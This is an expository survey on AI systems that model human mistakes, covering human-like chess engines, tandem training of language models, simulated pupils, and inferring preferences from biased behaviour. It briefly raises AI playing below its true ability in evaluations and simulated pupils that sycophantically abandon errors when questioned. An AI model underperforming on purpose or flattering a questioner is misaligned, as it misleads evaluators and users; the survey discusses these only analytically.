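In the tag-team games, each Expector move lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But Expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Compared with Leela, Expector lost 0.21 points more on each of its own moves, but its partner lost 0.84 points less. A move that is excellent for Leela may lead to a position in which only Leela can find the next good move.

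Some of that gap came from making the other team's Maia play worse. A version of Expector that only tried to trick the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own partner scored 57.0%. The second figure is the better guide to tasks without an opponent.

The strong players also needed the right model of their partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the weak player with a version of Stockfish about as strong as Maia, the Expector built for Maia scored only 44.0%. Stockfish makes different mistakes, so knowing how often a partner errs isn't enough. Expector did better with models of 23 individual people as partners. It used a general Maia model near each person's rating, and its median score was 53.3%.

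Expecting too many mistakes was riskier than expecting too few. Strong players designed for a 1900-rated partner still beat Leela's team in all six combinations of method and format when paired with the 1100-rated one. Those designed for the 1100-rated partner lost in three of the six when paired with the 1900-rated one. Hamade and colleagues suggest that these strong players took risks to set traps that the 1900-rated player didn't fall for. The study involved no human players, so its results depend on how well Maia represents them.

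### Language models that weaker partners can follow

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applied the tag-team idea to written reasoning. A strong and a weak language model take turns at random while writing the solution to a school mathematics problem. If the final answer is right, training makes the strong model more likely to write as it did. The weak model never changes, so the strong one has to write in a way the weak one can continue.

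In one test, the strong model at first used a special notation for calculations in 99% of its solutions. The weak model didn't use this notation, and after 20 training updates none of the strong model's solutions did either. The strong model still solved more problems than the weak one.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried this on competition mathematics, with an unchanged copy of the original model as the weak partner. They measured how often at least one of four attempts was right. When the two models took turns writing reasoning steps, the pair kept 99.8% of the strong model's solo score after tandem training, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training. The two methods produced strong models that were equally capable when working alone.

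The partner in both studies was another language model, so a person might still find the reasoning hard to follow. Jiao and colleagues also point out that a team can succeed even if the weak model understands nothing, for instance if the strong model corrects the weak one's errors.

### Opponents that make human mistakes

An AI opponent doesn't need to make mistakes if its only purpose is to win. But most people practicing or playing for fun need an opponent they can sometimes beat, and the kinds of mistakes it makes may matter as much as how many it makes.

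Suppose chess players at some skill level fall for a tempting capture 30% of the time. Someone who practises against a program that samples from an accurate model of these players can punish the mistake in about 30 of 100 such positions. Now suppose the opponent is instead a strong engine that plays a random legal move one time in five. With 30 legal moves available, the engine makes that capture by chance in 0.2/30 of these positions, or less than once in 100. The person often wins easily because of absurd blunders but gets almost no practice against the mistakes that human opponents make.

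Ashton Anderson, one of the creators of the chess engine Maia, hoped that an engine that captured human errors would be easier to learn from and play with, according to the University of Toronto's *New chess AI bridges gap between human and artificial intelligence*. But the announcement reports no measurements of enjoyment or learning.

The claim that human-like mistakes make better practice is plausible but unproven. Existing tests of human-like opponents mostly measure whether they seem human, but an opponent that seems strange might still be fun or instructive. To test learning, researchers could assign players at random to practise against either human-like programs or equally strong programs weakened by random mistakes, then compare the players' results against people some months later. They would need to check the programs' strengths in real games, as Allie's creators did.

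### Tutors that predict mistakes

A tutor should know which mistakes a pupil is likely to make, but it doesn't need to make them itself. An ordinary chess engine lists every move that falls short of its own standard. According to Anderson, Maia can pick out the repeated mistakes typical of a player's level, which the player could work on.

The same idea is much older in mathematics teaching. Brown and Burton's early program BUGGY diagnosed pupils' arithmetic errors as faulty procedures. For example, a pupil who answers 50 − 23 with 33 may always subtract the smaller digit from the larger one, or may only go wrong when subtracting from zero. A tutor can find out which by asking for 52 − 38. A pupil with the first habit answers 26, while a pupil who only struggles with zero correctly answers 14. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) uses language models to generate different lines of reasoning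 that lead to the same wrong answer, which could help a tutor avoid settling on one explanation too soon.

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which teachers who knew their students' misconceptions achieved better learning outcomes. Those teachers were human, and may have used this knowledge in ways a program can't. The case for tutoring programs that predict mistakes will rest mainly on plausibility until controlled trials compare them with otherwise identical programs that don't.

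### Simulated pupils

Trainee teachers can practise on simulated pupils, and developers can use them to test tutoring software. These pupils have to make mistakes that follow a consistent pattern. A simulated pupil who gets a random 30% of subtraction problems wrong may have the same score as one who fails whenever a problem requires borrowing, but only the second has a misconception for the teacher to find.

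Language models have difficulty playing a beginner. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they can't "unknow" a method they have learned, so expert knowledge still shapes their answers. The paper proposes specifying exactly which concepts, strategies and misconceptions the simulated pupil has, and judging the model by whether it stays within those limits.

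*StudentSim* (2026) cites evidence that simulated students solve a different share of problems than real students and make different types of error. In another study it cites, teachers found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language, emotionally flat and inconsistent from one turn to the next. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026) cites a finding that language models' own errors on mathematics problems don't match students' errors, so a weaker model is not necessarily a more realistic student.

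One of that paper's test questions shows how to check for a specific misconception. A program tests whether a list contains anything and, if so, whether its first item is 1. The list is empty, so Python skips the second test and the program prints "safe". A beginner who thinks Python always carries out both tests expects an error message. A simulated beginner with this misconception should choose the error message, not just any wrong answer.

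The misconception also has to last through the conversation, and *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tests whether it does. Suppose one tutor explains why borrowing is necessary and another only asks "Are you sure?" If the simulated pupil corrects itself whenever a tutor questions its answer, both tutors appear to succeed. A developer could then release the second, which would leave many real pupils as confused as before.

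Developers have two main ways to make the errors more reliable. They can train a language model on students' mistakes, as many studies listed in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) do, or they can write the misconception as a program. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* describes MalruleLib, a collection of documented misconceptions written as programs. A simulated pupil could use such a program to calculate its wrong answer and a language model to put it into words. This would keep the error consistent, but the designer would still have to decide what kind of explanation makes the pupil give up the misconception.

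### The cost of deliberate mistakes

A program designed to make mistakes can mislead people about its ability. A chess program presented as a person in rated games deceives its opponents and distorts their ratings. Openly labeling it as a program playing at an 1100 level avoids the deception. Researchers sometimes need to hide which player is a program, but they can still tell people that one is taking part, as in the Diplomacy tournament.

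Hidden mistakes can also mislead people about their own skill. A player who improves should win more often against an opponent they used to match. If the program secretly adjusts its level to keep games even, the player still wins half of them and may conclude that they haven't improved. The program can avoid this by showing the level it is playing at.

Weak play is also poor evidence of what a program can do. Even at low rating settings, Maia-2 still has the information it needs to play well. Anyone who judges a program's abilities for safety purposes therefore needs to know whether it is playing below its ability, and should test it at full strength.

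Deliberate mistakes can do harm when a task has real consequences. A simulated trainee nurse might state a dose ten times too high so that a teacher can practise catching the error. The same statement could injure someone if it reached a real patient's records, or if a student watching the exercise remembered it as correct. Such exercises need clear labels, a correction at the end and no connection to systems that act on the answers.

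A partner in a serious task may still need to behave as people expect. Jiao and colleagues note that a driving system can be better than the driver it assists and still be unsafe if the driver can't anticipate what it will do. The designer can have the system choose a predictable manoeuvre from among the safe ones, without copying drivers' errors. In chess, Expector's moves were slightly worse than Leela's by an engine's standard, but they made its team more likely to win. Such a move is reasonable when it improves the expected result for the people involved, which a deliberate blunder in traffic would not do.

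## Whether behaviour alone can separate mistakes from preferences

Mistakes are easier to identify in chess than in most settings, because an observer can assume that players want to win. An AI system that is learning what someone values can't assume the goal, because that is what it has to find out. A father who keeps losing to his young daughter may want to win but plan badly, or he may plan well and want her to win, and an observer can't tell which from his moves alone.

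A person's beliefs are easier to infer from their choices when their goal is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server who earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Researchers can take this reward function as given and use the server's choices to infer how likely the server thinks winning is. When the goal is unknown, choices don't fully determine it, even if the person never errs. Suppose someone faces 10 situations with three possible actions in each. There are 30 unknown rewards, but the action probabilities have only 20 free values, because they must sum to 1 in each situation. The researcher has to supply the other 10 restrictions.

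### Any goal fits any behaviour

The problem is worse when the person may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The observer looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour.

Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour under some planner. The proof uses a planner that outputs the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives. With such a planner, the father's moves are compatible with wanting to win, to lose or to keep his knights on white squares.

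Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations that fit anyone:

| Reward function | Planner | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Outputs the observed behaviour regardless | The person doesn't care what happens |
| 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | The person never makes a mistake |
| −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Everything the person does is a mistake |

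These explanations are implausible, but they fit the behaviour perfectly. An AI system that can't rule out any reward function has no safe option, because whatever it does, it will fall short of the best result under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

A model that only has to reproduce behaviour faithfully doesn't need to separate mistakes from preferences, because every explanation that fits the behaviour makes the same predictions. Separating them becomes a problem when a designer wants to correct the behaviour or satisfy the preferences behind it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes treating people as having goals in order to predict them from working out their preferences in order to satisfy them.

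*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the ambiguity with a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another until the outsider flips the switch back. If the machine "wants" to press the first button, the switch makes it malfunction, and if it wants to press the second, the switch repairs it. It may instead want to press whichever button the switch selects, in which case it never malfunctions. The same ambiguity arises when an advertisement changes what someone buys, since the advertisement may have informed them, manipulated them or changed their tastes.

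### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each degenerate explanation consists of that program plus a few extra lines, so it is nearly as short as any fitting pair can be.

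The correct explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it.

The correct explanation of a person's behaviour provably has a rival of similar length with the opposite reward function. Suppose a beginner wants to win at chess and looks one move ahead. The rival explanation is that the beginner wants to lose, but has a planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then looks one move ahead. The two reversals cancel out, so the moves are the same. An AI system that accepted the rival explanation would help the beginner lose.

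The argument depends partly on what counts as a similar length. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's initial probability, a reversal that adds 20 bits makes the rival explanation about a million times less likely. But the reversal could add almost no bits, because a program that minimizes a list of penalties is about as long as one that maximizes a list of rewards.

Which explanation is shortest also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the single character 0 and all the others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which operations such as reversing a sign take only short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But a language built to favour the correct explanation would be little help, because its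 designer would already need to know that explanation.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but an observer could still combine them by using one for some situations and another for the rest.

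Finally, the theorem allows any planner. An observer who accepts only noisy rationality, with β above zero, rules out the reversed planner and the planner that ignores rewards, but not a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they do. To exclude that person, the observer could require rewards to depend on outcomes, such as who wins, rather than on actions. These limits make inference possible, but the observer has to justify them with something other than the behaviour.

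### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such limits normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that favour one combination of planner and reward function over another that produces the same behaviour. Two examples are "people who play chess want to win" and "people mean it when they say they regret something".

*Normative assumptions regret* argues that normative assumptions are part of the definition of what a person wants, because no observation could show which of two equally good explanations of that person's behaviour is right. People can still judge an assumption by whether it gives a sensible account of what someone wants.

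Behaviour can rule out some combinations of assumptions, but it can't show by itself which assumption is wrong. In the earlier chess position, players chose a losing move more often than a drawing one. An observer has to give up either noisy rationality or the assumption that the players want the best result.

A weak assumption about how people make mistakes may also leave most of their preferences unknown. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning which actions are best. If an observer assumes only that these people's average loss from wrong choices eventually disappears, the observer can learn their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can learn more, because people then choose good alternatives more often than bad ones. But noisy rationality also requires people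 to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which is unrealistic for someone still learning.

### Mistakes that look like a different environment

Behaviour can be ambiguous even when the observer knows a person's goal and how they make decisions. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail. The user wants successes and learns from experience, but sometimes misperceives the result. An AI system sees which options the user chooses, but not whether they succeed.

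In one version, the distortion is fixed. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. The success rate that the user experiences is therefore:

apparent success rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

Suppose u = 0.8 and v = 0.2, and two options have true success rates of 0.9 and 0.5. The better option appears to succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the other with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options really succeed 74% and 50% of the time.

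Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices, of any length, if they start with the same beliefs and use the same learning rule. In simulations, even the best possible classifier was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. An observer who could also see the real results could tell the users apart.

The distortion can change what the person chooses. In the example, it reduces the better option's advantage from 40 percentage points to 24. If each success is worth $1, the better option is worth an extra 30 cents, but the person will eventually conclude that it isn't. An assistant might then infer that the option isn't worth the extra money.

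More severe distortions can make the worse option look better. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the better option appears to succeed 35% of the time and the worse one 55%. The user will come to prefer the worse option, and will look just like someone choosing correctly in a different environment.

### When an intervention can reveal bias

Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. Here, the distortion grows with the user's confidence. Someone almost certain that an option works will perceive nearly all of its failures as successes and become even more confident.

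In 1,824 of 4,000 simulated runs, users got stuck with an option that worked only half the time, while growing almost certain that it always worked. After 1,000 rounds, users with confirmation bias had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by choosing inferior options. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone.

An AI system can detect a user's bias towards an option by making that option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user notices and switches, but a strongly biased one perceives most of the failures as successes and keeps choosing it. Assuming equal numbers of each type, the test took 16 rounds to classify about 95% of users correctly if the system could also force them to keep choosing the option, and 27 rounds if they could choose freely.

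The same test can fail for a fixed distortion. If v = 0, the biased user perceives every failure correctly and misses only some successes. Biased and unbiased users therefore react identically to forced failures, and the test cannot distinguish them. If v is above zero, the biased user perceives some forced failures as successes (about one in five when v = 0.2) and so behaves differently from an unbiased user, who perceives none as successes. Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how many failures the system would need in this case.

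The test also forces failures on people who have no bias. Unbiased simulated users experienced an average of 16.1 when the system controlled their choices and 9.6 when it didn't. An investment app that used this test would have to make a customer's favourite fund lose money, or pretend it had, about ten times. Many customers would lose trust in the app or stop using it, and the app might misclassify their annoyance as a change of belief.

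Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real use and say that developers should never fabricate results. They recommend low-stakes tests that users consent to, with counter-evidence they can check. They have not tried the method on people, whose biases may be weaker and may change over time. Weaker biases are harder to detect because biased users then behave more like unbiased ones. Detecting a bias also doesn't show how to correct it, or whether correcting it would make the person better off.

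### Whether a rational agent hides inside the person

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They have traditionally assumed that people choose what is best for them. But experiments show that choices also depend on details that seem irrelevant, so economists have to decide which choices to trust.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying on choices without guessing at the goals behind them. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the person sometimes chooses each, they treat the evidence as ambiguous.

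To reduce the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel set aside choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. Suppose someone chooses one option after hearing both described, but chooses the other when part of the description is in writing and the room is too dark to read it. The economist should trust the first choice. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left. They choose differently when they notice the traffic, so stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit.

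Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person makes under suspect conditions and contradicts under better ones. This definition requires a normative assumption about which conditions are suspect, but not a hidden set of true preferences. Bernheim and Rangel suggest identifying suspect conditions with evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or with a simple test of whether the person knew the important facts.

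People's choices can conflict even when they understand their options. Suppose someone today chooses fruit for tomorrow's lunch, but would choose cake if asked at lunchtime. Asking them today which choice should count doesn't settle the conflict, because their answer is also a judgement made in advance. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the conflict as unresolved unless there is another reason to distrust one of the choices.

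Many economists try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as overpaying for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing, but argue that many inconsistent choices have no correct version to recover.

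In one experiment, people who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while people who had received the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups had the same options, so the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is wrong. If one person had both valuations, Bernheim and Rangel's method could rank the mug above $2 and below $8, but could not rank it against $5.

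Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't make either option better overall, he can take the more prominent one without any error of reasoning. If he thought rationality required a fixed preference, he could pick one arbitrarily, but it would not be a preference Joe already had.

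Defenders of the approach reply that it doesn't need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases its defence on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how they reason). An economist can then look for a coherent version of someone's preferences without claiming that any part of their mind already contains it.

This answers the psychological objection, but there may be several coherent versions of a person's preferences. Someone with two valuations of a mug could become consistent by adopting either one, or by settling on $5. The designer of an idealized model should therefore allow it to give a range or no answer, because a model that always reports one true preference will sometimes report one that doesn't exist.

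### What other evidence can supply

Choices made with better information are especially useful for identifying mistakes when people agree about the goal. If customers switch to a cheaper electricity tariff once they see what each tariff would cost them, their earlier choice was probably a mistake. Infante and colleagues also describe a method that infers people's beliefs from their bets, assuming that people prefer more money to less. If someone bets as if it rains on 60% of days, but it rains on only 30%, an economist can work out what they would have chosen with the correct figure.

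Stated regret can help when the goal is less clear. *Normative assumptions regret* describes someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy when they get the sword but unhappy when they get the iPhone. If the observer assumes these statements are sincere, they can infer that the person prefers the sword. If the person also tries to get the sword whenever they can, the simplest remaining explanation is that they are acting rationally on that preference. Simplicity therefore becomes useful once the observer combines it with a normative assumption.

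But people don't always say what they feel. Someone may praise a present to avoid hurting a relative. And if a person regrets every choice, their regret reveals little about which one was wrong. *Normative assumptions* points out that asking people which of their statements to trust doesn't solve this, since they may mislead or be mistaken about that too.

Reflection can change a person's choices, as it did for the statistician Leonard Savage. He considered two pairs of options. The first pair was a certain $500,000 or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage initially preferred the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, which together violated his own theory of rational choice.

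He then imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each situation, 89 of the tickets give the same prize whichever option he picks. For the other 11, he chooses in both situations between $500,000 on every ticket and $2.5 million on ten of them. Savage concluded that he should choose the same way both times, though he still felt drawn to his original answers. His reflection shows that he wanted to follow the theory, but someone else could reasonably reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

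Knowing how someone reached a decision can help an observer distinguish between goals that would lead to the same choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, having calculated from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, having decided from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would need to know what each part of the program represented, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

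People also share many judgements about what counts as a mistake. Almost everyone thinks it is a bias to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. *Normative assumptions* compares this with offering more because the seller was friendly, which seems more reasonable, and with doing so in a public broadcast, which seems entirely rational. Something other than the product changes the offer in each case, but people object only when they think it shouldn't matter. Likewise, few people think it irrational to prefer cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch.

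An AI system could learn from people which choices count as mistakes, but their judgements vary between cultures, and people often overlook their own biases. If people agree that a choice is a mistake, the designer has a reason to treat it as one. But adopting one group's standard when people disagree would impose that group's values on everyone else.

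## Inferring what people want from choices that contain mistakes

An observer can't separate mistakes from preferences using behaviour alone, but can estimate a person's reward function from their choices by assuming a particular model of error. The accuracy of the estimate depends on what kind of errors the person makes and how closely the model matches them.

### What a perfect chooser hides

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between A and B, and A is better for them. A perfect chooser takes A every time, whether A is slightly or much better. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes A 52.5% of the time if it is worth 0.1 more than B, and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more. An observer who knows β can therefore infer how strongly the person prefers A from how often they mistakenly choose B.

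Small differences take a lot of data to detect. The observer needs about 1,500 choices to bring the 95% margin of error down to 2.5 percentage points, the gap between 52.5% and an even split. Too much noise also makes choices uninformative, because at β = 0 the person picks at random regardless of what they want.

### What a wrong β does

If a noisily rational person picks A seven times for every three times they pick B, then:

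β × (value of A − value of B) = ln(7/3) = 0.85

The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value, so the difference is 0.85 if β is 1, 1.69 if β is 0.5, and 0.28 if β is 3.

A wrong β can change which preference looks stronger, even though it doesn't change which option the observer thinks is better in each choice. Suppose a traveller picks seats in a hurry (β = 0.5), choosing the window over the aisle 7 times out of 10, and picks hotels carefully (β = 3), choosing quiet ones over central ones 9 times out of 10. The true differences in value are 1.69 for seats and 0.73 for hotels, but an observer who assumes β = 1 for both would estimate them as 0.85 and 2.20. An assistant that used these estimates and could satisfy only one preference would choose the quiet hotel, though the traveller cares more about the window seat.

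Comparing people can reveal differences in β if they want the same things. If one person chooses A over B 7 times out of 10 and another does so 9 times out of 10, the second person's β must be 2.6 times the first's. But the second person may just like A more, in which case the assumption of a shared reward function is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates rewards and rationality together from comparisons of language-model answers, and shows that this joint problem is generally not convex, so a search for the best-fitting combination can get stuck on a worse one.

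β can even differ between aspects of one task. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup may attend to speed and forget to keep the cup away from a laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks for further demonstrations aimed at what the person may have neglected. It gives the first and the targeted demonstrations separate sets of β values but assumes one reward function for both. The robot can then treat the careless first attempt as inattention and not as a sign that the person doesn't care about the laptop.

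### Biases that reveal more than perfect rationality

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with eight kinds of error and measured how well an observer could infer what they wanted. They started from the Bellman equation, which a perfect planner solves:

V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of the sum over next situations s′ of P(s′) × (r + γ × V(s′))

V(s) is the best total reward the person can expect from situation s onwards. P(s′) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each kind of error changes one part of the equation.

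| Kind of error | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | Better actions become more likely instead of certain |
| Illusion of control | The person misjudges how predictable the results of an action are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good results seem more likely than they are, or less likely |
| Prospect bias | Large rewards feel smaller, and losses get a different weight from gains |
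| Extremal | The best moment counts instead of the total |
| Short planning | The person looks only a few steps ahead |
| Steep discounting | γ is too low |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The person discounts the near future steeply and the distant future gently |

A planner with γ = 0.99, for example, values a reward of 10 that is three steps away at 9.7, and passes up an immediate reward of 2 to get it. With γ = 0.5, the distant reward is worth only 1.25, so the person takes the immediate reward.

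Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried a reward, and each reward could take one of four values, which gave 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew the kind and strength of the person's error and watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. To update the probability of each candidate, the observer multiplied it by the chance that a person with that reward function would behave as observed, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. Because this calculation was exact, any remaining uncertainty came from the behaviour.

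The score was the log loss on the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores 4.16. For every kind of error except prospect bias, an observer with enough data learned more from a person who made that error, at one or more strengths, than from a perfectly rational person. An optimistic person was the most informative, followed by one who treats all possible results of an action as almost equally likely, and then a noisily rational person with β = 10.

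A second test, on a small grid of ice with holes, shows why. A rational person near a hole moves away from it regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward, so the optimist's move reveals which reward that is.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally.

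| Steps the driver plans ahead | Observer's log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, 25% is what the observer started with, so the best planner's driving revealed almost nothing.

In the random environments, the researchers compared perfect rationality with each error at its best strength, which they picked after seeing the results. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The experiment shows that errors can be informative, but it doesn't show that real people's errors are informative.

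### When inference is worse than none

Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat every biased person as noisily rational with β = 10. The resulting loss of accuracy was much larger than any difference in accuracy between the kinds of error. In some cases the observer did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities.

More data can make such a mistake worse. For example, a short-sighted person might always walk to a nearby reward because they can't see a distant one. An observer starts with a 50% probability that the distant reward is larger, and assumes that people walk to the larger reward 95% of the time. After one walk the observer puts the probability that the distant reward is larger at 5%, and after two walks at 0.3%. If the distant reward is larger, the observer's log loss has risen from 0.69 to 5.9. An observer who knew about the short sight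 would have stayed at 50%, because the person would take the same walk either way.

The model of error didn't have to be exact. Knowing the kind of error but not its strength often gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. Even an observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, assuming steep discounting when the person really planned only a few steps ahead, did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

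All of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues give two reasons. Researchers can't assign a bias to a real person, who will have a mixture of biases, some unknown. They also can't check an inferred reward function against the true one, because they would have to infer the true one from behaviour or statements that may contain the same errors. The results therefore show how much an observer could learn with the right model, but not how to find that model for a real person. The suggestion that people might deliberately act short-sightedly when teaching robots also remains untested.

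### Treating a repeated mistake as a habit

The Boltzmann policy distribution, which Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate with the commuter who keeps taking route A, applies the formula for noisy rationality to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

They combine this with a starting weight that favours consistent policies, meaning those that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation.

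Suppose 80% of commuters habitually take the better route B, 20% habitually take A, and everyone follows their habit on 90% of days. Before seeing a particular commuter, the observer gives route A a 26% probability. This rises to 65% after the commuter takes A for one day, and to 90% after four days in a row on A. If the observer used an ordinary noisy rationality model with a known goal, the probability would stay at 26%.

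The same change makes an observer more cautious about what people want. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether the commuter values the scenery on route A, and thinks that 80% of people who value it would take A, compared with 20% of the others. If each day is a separate decision, four days on route A multiply the odds that the commuter values the scenery by 4⁴ = 256. If the commuter chose a habit once and has followed it exactly since, the odds increase only by a factor of 4, whether the observer sees four days or 400.

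There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns random numbers into a policy. Training rewarded it for policies that score well and differ from each other. They then sampled 50,000 policies, recorded how each one behaved, and trained a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. None of this required human data, because they assumed the observer knew the person's goal.

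In the first test, simulated people carried apples around an obstacle, each going in their usual direction between 50% and 100% of the time. The policy distribution predicted all of them better than noisy rationality did, especially the most consistent ones.

The second test used recordings of real people playing the cooking game Overcooked in three kitchens. Noisy rationality did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution, which adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes, did almost as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games. Most recorded actions were standing still, which makes scores easy to inflate. When the researchers left those actions out, noisy rationality improved but still did worse than the other two, and the policy distribution's most likely action was right slightly less often than the imitation model's.

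Finally, they used each model to train a cooking partner and paired the partners with a simulated person. Partners trained with the policy distribution consistently did better than those trained with noisy rationality. But a version that could remember the person's earlier actions did about as well as one that couldn't, so the improvement may have come from practising with varied partners rather than from learning anyone's habits.

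Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model which can't explain behaviour when the goal is known can't recover an unknown goal. They expect a better predictor to help with reward inference, but they did not test this. Their expectation is plausible, but a model that can explain repetition as habit can also more easily mistake a real preference for habit.

### Learning the error model from data

Researchers would not need to choose a list of biases if they could learn a person's planner from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The people were rational, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation by nearby rewards, each with and without noise.

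The researchers represented the planner as a neural network and needed an extra assumption to make the problem solvable. In their first method, they assumed that the observer knew the rewards in 7,000 grids, used those grids to learn the planner, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In their second, they assumed that people are close to rational. They trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

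The table shows how much reward a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Observer's model of the person | All simulated people | Perfectly rational person | Noisily rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
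| Learned, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |

Without the near-rational starting point, the second method scored 2.6%.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner recovered 98.1%, about 11 points more than the first learned method. Their full results are more favourable to learning than this comparison suggests. The exact planner, which assumed almost no error, beat the learned methods for every person whose choices had no noise, but it recovered only 8.7% for the noisily rational person and 71.9% on average. An exact planner that assumed the right kind of error would have done best, but the observer would have had to know which kind to assume.

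### How much a small error in the model matters

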